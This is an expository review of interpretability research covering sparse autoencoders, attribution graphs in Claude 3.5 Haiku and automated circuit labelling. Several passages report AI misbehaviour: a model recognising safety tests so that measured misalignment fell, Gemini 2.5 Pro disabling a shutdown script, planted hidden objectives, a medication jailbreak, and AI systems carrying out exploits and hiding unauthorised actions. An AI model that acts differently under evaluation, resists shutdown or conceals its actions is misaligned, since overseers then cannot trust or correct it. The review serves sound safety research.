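An SAE could also produce tidy features that reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues' check with shuffled weights had been reassuring, but it covered only a one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the check on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of the features, and measured how well the descriptions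 predicted where each feature was active.

Features from the random copies had relatively low scores in the smallest models, but in the largest, their scores overlapped with those from the trained networks. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The features from random networks must therefore depend on consistent patterns in the text. They suggest that language is already made up of many rare elements, and that a random network may preserve this structure well enough for an SAE to find it.

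Features in the random networks usually responded to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he thinks the result mainly shows how poor automatic interpretation still is. That seems right, since a high score shows that someone can describe a feature, and single-token features are easy to describe. But researchers had been using these scores as evidence that their SAEs worked.

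The second check was to train an SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model, the data and the data's order the same, and changed only the SAE's random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder). For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

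In a smaller model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42% of their features. Even among nine such dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings, so a single training run misses concepts that another would find. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* makes this look less damaging. In it, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear from run to run contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones matter little individually, and most respond to rare surface details of the text. Groups of them also tend to cover the same small region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions differ. If this is right, the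 region is a property of the model, but its division into features depends partly on chance, so a researcher who interprets one unstable feature is interpreting a partly arbitrary direction.

### Searching for something unknown

Most of these tests compared methods for finding or producing a concept chosen in advance. Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it, and a probe learns directly from those examples. SAEs don't need such examples, so their defenders say the fairer test is whether they reveal things that nobody thought to look for.

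Anthropic's auditing game, also from 2025, came closer to that. Researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden objective, and teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it, some of them with SAEs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting the hidden goal as one of the useful things SAEs have done. It also lists a discovery about hallucination. Researchers came across some features that were active when a model knew facts about the person or thing in the prompt, and others that were active when it did not. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts or claim not to know the answer to a simple question.

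The game also had an easier solution. The teams had access to a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were the suspicious ones used to plant the objective. Marks, who worked on the game, reports that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning and needs no access to the model's internals, was a good baseline. The game therefore shows that SAEs can contribute to an investigation, but not that the investigators needed them. A developer worried about a real model might have no such documents to find, and then search would not help.

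Marks sees another use that doesn't depend on surprises. Suppose a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies has learned to rely on gender, and the only available data mixes the two. A probe for gender needs examples that separate them. With an SAE, a person can read the descriptions of the features the classifier uses and delete those about gender, as Marks and colleagues had done in earlier work. Here too, the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the text later did well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expects the SAE approach to help where no list of words would cover the problem. It relies on a person to judge which features to remove, which is the kind of judgement that automation was meant to reduce.

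Garriga-Alonso defends SAEs more generally. He considers them the best attempt so far to identify the concepts a language model uses, and he thinks full understanding is impossible without finding those concepts. He calls the turn against SAEs an overcorrection and wants people to try many more ways of training them. He also admits that SAEs did not help in his own research on small recurrent networks, where manual analysis was possible. He says manual analysis is "still better, but is too expensive at scale". This is close to the critics' argument against manual analysis, except that he doesn't claim the scalable method already matches it.

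### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team would give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. Their own experiment alone would not have persuaded them, but they also cited the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, and another in which SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. The successes they knew of mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. They argued that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a major advance. They planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several, especially for investigating mysterious failures.

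In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further and gave up its aim of fully reverse-engineering networks. It now recommends "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a "proxy task" on current models that gives measurable evidence of progress towards it. They should try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new methods only when those fail. The team also welcomes exploratory work, but suggests checking after about two weeks whether it has produced anything useful.

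The team's reasons come partly from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features, and later decided it had learned little from this. Nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what a slightly lower error would make possible, and the errors showed no sign of disappearing. Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways worth investigating directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

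Its main example concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests because it often recognised them as tests. Anthropic researchers calculated a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this much simpler method, although Google DeepMind says that in 2024 it would have predicted they would make such steering easier. The team acknowledges that the direction may have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have directly caused some of the increase.

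In another case, Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and, without needing to look inside the network, concluded that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

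Critics have attacked the new policy from several sides. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports it, points out that the team never explains how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Google DeepMind recognises this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching open admissions such as "I should lie now" but misses strategic deception. It proposes that researchers keep looking for ways in which the task and the goal could diverge, which only works if they think of them.

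In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects to combining two aims and tells researchers to commit to either "understanding the machine" or "moving the metric". A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay argued that nobody can predict what the most important discoveries will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its uses. Google DeepMind concedes that this may be true and that its own members disagree about how much open-ended research to do. But it thinks the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it. A few days later, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, published a defence of full understanding.

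The strongest support for the policy is the year the team spent on SAEs. Reconstruction error was also a proxy, and a bad one because it wasn't tied to a practical task where failure would have exposed the problem. The new proxies can mislead too, but researchers can see when a method fails to detect harmful requests.

### Scaling or the training objective

Researchers who had hoped to understand models better by putting more computing power into SAEs could argue that the SAEs behind these results were still too small. The largest in Kantamneni and colleagues' study had about a million features, compared with nearly 34 million in the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind notes that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones leave in their reconstruction error.

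But dictionary size is unlikely to be the main reason SAEs failed on these tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionaries with 16,000 features did about as well as those with a million. Larger dictionaries mainly add rarer concepts, and harmful requests and living rooms are not rare concepts. Paulo and Belrose's result is also a bad sign for scaling, because dictionaries trained from different starting points agreed less as they grew. If SAEs were converging on one true list of features, larger dictionaries should at least still agree on the common ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that they may, and that they disagree mostly about rare features.

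Other evidence also counts against the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction from a few active features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstruct activations more accurately, but they were only slightly better as probes, and the trend was not statistically significant. Top-k SAEs, which reconstruct activations especially well, were also less consistent from one run to the next than the older kind with a sparsity penalty. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Bad labels or an unclear concept, such as harmful intent, can't explain this result.

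Changing the training objective may improve SAEs. In a fault called absorption, a general feature such as "starts with L" stays inactive on the word "lion" because a more specific feature for "lion" activates instead. Smith and colleagues point to Matryoshka SAEs, which make a fairly small change to the objective and seem to have reduced absorption substantially. They argue that future work should try to fix particular faults like this one rather than lower reconstruction error.

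These results don't support going back to tracing circuits by hand, because linear probes and LoRA also learn from data, as Sutton recommends, and they need far less computation than an SAE. They had the advantage of being trained on examples of what the test measured, while the SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations. Such examples are cheap when people can already name the concept, and AxBench's cost less than a cent per concept. But there are no examples of concepts nobody has thought of, and no agreed score to optimize in training.

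## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model combines features to get from a prompt to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) showed how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. A program proposes the circuit, and researchers interpret and test it.

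### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing circuits because each of their features is usually a mixture of many neurons. Tracing how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it means following the influence through all those neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Patching can measure the effect on one prompt, but the effect may differ on another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature. A single experiment can't show whether the Polish feature always has this effect, or whether a feature for English surnames would have it too.

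Their solution is to replace the neurons with a transcoder. It has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, instead of rebuilding the activation it was given. Its training minimises

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i

where x is the layer's input, TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction and z_i is the strength of feature i. Each feature has an encoder vector e_i, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector d_i, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

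z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Only the feature's activation, z_i, depends on the prompt; the dot product is fixed. If the Polish-surname feature is active at strength 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the feature contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Without knowing which method had produced each feature, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features, so the simpler arithmetic did not make the features harder to interpret.

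### The cross-layer version

Models often repeat or strengthen the same information over several layers. When Ameisen and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" included a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They therefore developed a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

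ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

where a_k lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and D_{k→ℓ} contains the vectors they add at layer ℓ. The seven-step path collapsed into features in the first layer.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may misrepresent the model. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, their graph is unfaithful to it.

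The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train transcoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models on one Nvidia H100 chip. A transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter model. One with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model, roughly 18 times as long. A developer only has to train the transcoder once per model and can then use it to draw any number of graphs.

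### The replacement model

What Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of all the MLP layers and keeps the original attention heads. The researchers tested how often it predicts the same next token as the original, using a small 18-layer research model and only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The best version agreed only 50% of the time, partly because errors in early layers feed into later ones. Haiku's transcoder had a larger reconstruction error than the small model's (21.7% against about 11.5%), even though it used more features per token (235 against 88).

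A model that is wrong half the time doesn't reliably represent the original, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original, calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token, and add it to the prediction. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what causes them.

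The researchers also freeze each head's attention weights, and the factors by which the model rescales the stream, at their values from the original run. With these fixed, all the direct effects of one feature on another are linear. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, because the corrections guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to an approximation of a curve near one point, which matches the curve there but can diverge from it further away.

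### From Dallas to Austin

A graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The edge from a feature s to a later node t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of s. The weight w_{s→t} adds up all the direct routes between them, both through the stream at one token and through the frozen attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges that enter it, and the feature is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

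In a well-known example from the companion paper, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph showed the two-step route and a weaker direct connection from "Dallas". The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation, and each row stands for a group of features.

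| From | Strength | Weight | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Texas |
| State | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Texas |
| Error | | | 0.2 | Texas |
| Capital | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Say a capital |
| State | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Say a capital |
| Texas | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | Say Austin |
| Say a capital | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Say Austin |
| Dallas | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Say Austin |
| Error | | | 0.4 | Say Austin |

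The edges into "Texas" add up to 2.5, which becomes its strength in the later rows. In the same way, "say a capital" gets 2.0 and "say Austin" gets 4.0.

Attribution patching uses a similar formula, but only as an estimate. In attribution graphs the result is exact, but only for the corrected replacement model, so the approximation comes from the transcoder rather than the arithmetic.

### Pruning, labelling and grouping

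A real graph is much larger than this one. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the parts that matter least. It ignores the signs of the edges, divides each by the total entering its target, and puts the resulting shares in a matrix A. It then adds up the influence along paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas". "Dallas" therefore contributes 40% through "Texas" and 10% directly, or 50% in total. Errors account for 14% of the influence, and words in the prompt account for the other 86%. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence came from the prompt, compared with 37% when they used a separate transcoder for each layer.

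The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The researchers call these thresholds arbitrary, and the pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

People do most of the remaining work. They read the texts in which each feature is active and label it. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but found human ones more reliable. Researchers then combine related features into groups called supernodes. For example, when the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers treat the three as one because only the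 initial D matters for the acronym. They tried several ways of automating this grouping, but none could produce all the groups they needed.

More computing power does not necessarily reduce this work. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder captures more of the computation but leaves people with more features to combine.

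Labels can also be wrong. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could check what a feature does on all 10,000 possible problems, and they found that they had made many mistakes when relying on ordinary text. One feature they had taken to mean "the answer ends in 5" responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Features about refusal or harm have no such complete list of cases, so mistakes in their labels are harder to catch.

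### Checking a graph by intervention

Because the replacement model may not work the way the original does, a graph is only a hypothesis, and researchers test it by changing features in the original model. They often set a group's features to the negative of their usual strength. In the invented example, this would change the contribution of "Texas" to "say Austin" from 2.0 to −2.0 and reduce the total from 4.0 to zero. In a more specific test on Haiku, described in the companion paper, researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones taken from another prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence for the two-step route, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

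Addition gave less tidy results. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one set of features estimating the size of the sum while another computes its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

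Across many pairs of features, the influence the graphs assigned correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. The replacement model predicted the effects of a change quite well one layer later but much worse over many layers. Larger transcoders did not improve these long-range predictions and sometimes made them worse. The published tests are also fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed, so the tests could not detect any influence a feature has on where attention heads read from.

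Researchers can also test the method on mechanisms that earlier work has explained. Goodfire did this in its contribution to a set of replications and extensions, which researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published through Neuronpedia. The addition graphs can be checked in a similar way, and they broadly agree with an earlier study of individual neurons by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models add by combining many rough rules.

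### The cost of a useful graph

The companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and its case studies come from those successes. Anthropic's estimate that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a short prompt therefore leaves out the time spent on unsuccessful attempts.

In the earlier illustration, the newer tools took 60 hours per behaviour and manual analysis took 500. If only one graph in four is useful and the failures take as long as the successes, each useful graph takes 240 hours. Researchers can probably give up on many failures sooner, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, the advantage over manual analysis is much smaller than the speed of the software suggests. Using language models to interpret the graphs could reduce these hours, but someone would then have to check the interpretations.

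### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic, but it leaves out why heads attend to particular tokens, which is one of the main things circuit researchers want to explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to "Sally" in the prompt, but it doesn't show that an induction head found the name by attending to the token that had followed "Aunt" before. Older methods could reveal this, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own might count as a regression here.

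Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When Haiku chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the letter B back to the label of the right option but omitted the step that identified that option as right. In Chinchilla, the Correct Letter heads carry out this step. The researchers had to investigate further by hand, and found three features that respond to correct answers.

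Error nodes can hide even more. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text too, so this is a serious weakness for safety work.

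The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can explain the model's output. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are switched off by familiar names. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They had to suspect that something was missing before they could look for it, and the method was meant to make that kind of guess unnecessary.

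### Wrong answers under apparent harmful intent

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) addressed the problem of attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

Instead of an attribution graph, they used features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, to explain individual attention scores. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position:

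score ≈ Σ_i Σ_j q_i · k_j

Here q_i is what feature i adds to the query and k_j is what feature j adds to the key. If 200 features are active at each position, a single attention score involves 40,000 feature pairs, which is why attention is hard to include in a graph.

The researchers compared three explanations and were left with interference in the heads that normally fetch the right letter. The model did not appear to treat the wrong answer as true, since a feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. A later step did not appear to be reversing a correct choice either, since the heads were already attending to the wrong option much of the time. In the feature pairs behind the interference, a feature that is active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative contributed to the query, and features for harmful phrases contributed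 to the key. Together they lowered the attention score, with an effect 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs.

Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked just as well. This narrower test matters because suppressing the feature everywhere could have made the model more willing to answer for many other reasons.

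The account is incomplete, because suppressing the harm feature on the right answer did not reliably restore accuracy, although strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting. People wrote the questions, chose the three explanations and picked out the important feature. In that sense, the study is manual circuit analysis with learned features as its parts. It also drew on earlier work on answer-selecting heads, including the Chinchilla study, and this supports Nanda's view that findings from one model can help explain another.

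*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining what heads in Haiku do across ordinary text. It reports that those answer-selecting heads use the same mechanism to select items in many other kinds of text. More generally, it finds that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour elsewhere, so a circuit found on one set of prompts may be misleading about what its heads do.

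### Reading circuits for all prompts at once

Researchers would not need a new graph for every prompt if they could read the fixed connections between features directly. These connections, called virtual weights, are the dot products in Dunefsky and colleagues' formula. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues found that most of the connections made sense when they looked only at features active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems.

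Elsewhere, the connections were hard to interpret. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors must overlap. Because of this interference, two features can have a large weight between them even though they are never active together. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote that they had turned to graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid this problem.

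In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder for its MLP layer and wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. In one example, the model has reached the "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" and should predict "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only make predictions worse, but other paths outweigh it.

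The team scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output, and helpfulness measures how much worse the model predicts text without it. A large weight could be useful, harmful or irrelevant, so size alone was not a reliable measure of a weight's role. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats, so the model gave the right token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% increased the loss by 0.07 nats, or about 7% less probability, but left about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the team cut the number of weights to roughly the size of the original, the model's predictions became much worse. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so the remaining complexity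 is not just noise that a better filter could remove.

Some of these helpful weights contribute very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, though this ignores the combined effect of removing many weights. They conclude that further progress depends on finding better units than these tokens and features. Their measurements would not work for all kinds of weights in a frontier model, and even in this model, helpfulness took too much computation to calculate for every weight. Ranking the same connections with more computing power would therefore not be enough to make the model readable.

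### Anthropic's new priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying how models think at other levels of abstraction. Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words, are one way to study a model without first tracing its circuits.

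Google DeepMind made a similar move a year earlier, partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, whereas Lindsey emphasises what newer models do. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but more of the reasoning is now not written down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants better methods for monitoring activations directly.

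Researchers also investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team has put significant effort into finding out why these incidents happened, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it is suited to questions about a single event. But an agent's record of its work can be thousands of times longer than the prompts in these studies. Investigators also can't wait for a complete account of the model before they explain what it did.

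## Language models that label and explain circuits

A program can draw an attribution graph, but in Anthropic's studies people did most of the labelling and grouping of features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate of one to two researcher-hours per graph for this step. Researchers have been trying to automate this work with language models since 2023, first for single neurons and more recently for whole circuits.

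### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented an automatic way to describe a neuron and grade the description. The researchers, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), used three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads passages with the neuron's activation written next to each token, and writes a short description of what activates it.
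2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 sees only the description and the text, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. **Score.** A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is close to 1 if they rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The numbers below are invented. They show how two descriptions of the same neuron would score on one short passage.

| | The | tennis | match | ended | late | Correlation |
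|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "sport" | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "time" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | −0.60 |

Bills and colleagues ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. More capable models wrote explanations that scored higher, so OpenAI expected the approach to improve as AI did. But the method worked less well for explaining larger models.

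Even a high-scoring explanation covers only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which would get the same explanation whether it made the model capitalise the next word or helped it count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly, checking whether a neuron is active on all texts about the concept in its explanation and no others, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

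The price of such labels fell quickly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, calculated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At that rate, labeling the 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost about $10,000. Label quality was a bigger problem than cost, as AxBench's poor results with published labels showed.

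### ADAG: grouping neurons by what they do

*ADAG*, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) published in April, automates the whole route from a set of prompts to a labelled circuit. It starts with attribution graphs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in which the nodes are MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. For each neuron it calculates

- input attribution = x_i · ∂a/∂x_i, the part of the neuron's activation a that comes from input token i;
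- output contribution = a · ∂L_j/∂a, the amount the neuron adds to the logit L_j of a possible next token.

People usually label a neuron by reading the words around its strongest activations. Arora and colleagues found that after the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens are increasingly insufficient to explain a neuron's activation, so this method misses much of the context that matters.

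ADAG then groups neurons that have similar inputs and similar effects. If p is the similarity of two neurons' input attributions and q the similarity of their output contributions, their overall similarity on a prompt is

s = 2pq / (p + q)

with negative values of p and q counted as zero. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words (p = 0.9) but push the answer in opposite directions (q = −0.5). Their ordinary average would be 0.2, but s is zero, which keeps them apart. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the neurons into groups using these similarities. One language model writes several descriptions of each group, another predicts the group's attributions from each description, and the pipeline keeps the description with the best predictions.

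The first test used the Dallas prompt. Researchers had already grouped the neurons in its circuit by hand, so an expert and a language model could describe the same eight groups. On inputs they scored about equally, 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the model. On outputs the model did much better, at 0.812 against 0.648. However, the model's figure is for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score, which gives it an advantage.

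Arora and colleagues then let ADAG form its own groups. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Removing a group that ADAG had labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered that probability to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing another group, for the first token of capital cities, made the model answer "Texas". Both results fit the two-step mechanism that people had found before.

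The second test used a known jailbreak with no published circuit to compare against. The user complains about Llama's "ridiculous" advice, says they are in a rush, and asks about five leftover pills. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. ADAG traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Arora and colleagues then removed or doubled individual groups on the original prompt and had another model judge 50 answers each time. With no groups changed, 28% of the answers were harmful.

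| ADAG's label for the group | Harmful answers, group removed | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups are useful discoveries. One is active on the word "pills" and steers the model towards a safe answer, while the other responds to "ridiculous" and does the opposite. The remaining labels are much less helpful. "Medication safety deflection" suggests a protective role, but removing that group eliminated the harmful answers and doubling it produced more of them. Both removing and doubling the "unsafe pill advice framing" group made the model's answers worse. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group mostly handles general instruction-following.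 ADAG chooses labels that predict attributions, but such a label can still be wrong about what an intervention will do. The interventions revealed the useful groups and would have done so without labels.

A person also still chooses the number of groups, which determines how finely the explanation divides the circuit. Arora and colleagues used 64 groups for the capitals and 20 for the pills.

### Annotating a graph for a few cents

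Patel and colleagues used a simpler method, in which GPT-5 mini annotates graphs of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or drops groups that add nothing. A graph with about 80 nodes costs three to six cents to annotate, and one with about 585 nodes costs 61 cents.

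The comparison used 15 graphs that people had annotated. Another model was given a group's description and ten features, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It was right 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. When it had to find the texts that activate a group's features, it scored about 82% for both kinds of group.

The first comparison is biased towards the automatic method, because GPT-5 mini forms its groups by reading feature descriptions, which makes it easy for another model to match those descriptions to the group. People also consider a feature's role in the prompt, and may group features whose descriptions look different. The results show that the automatic groups are coherent, but not that they divide the computation correctly.

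A better test used 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of them. In two of the three failures, the features were present but the pipeline missed them, and in the third the graph did not contain them. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. On arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

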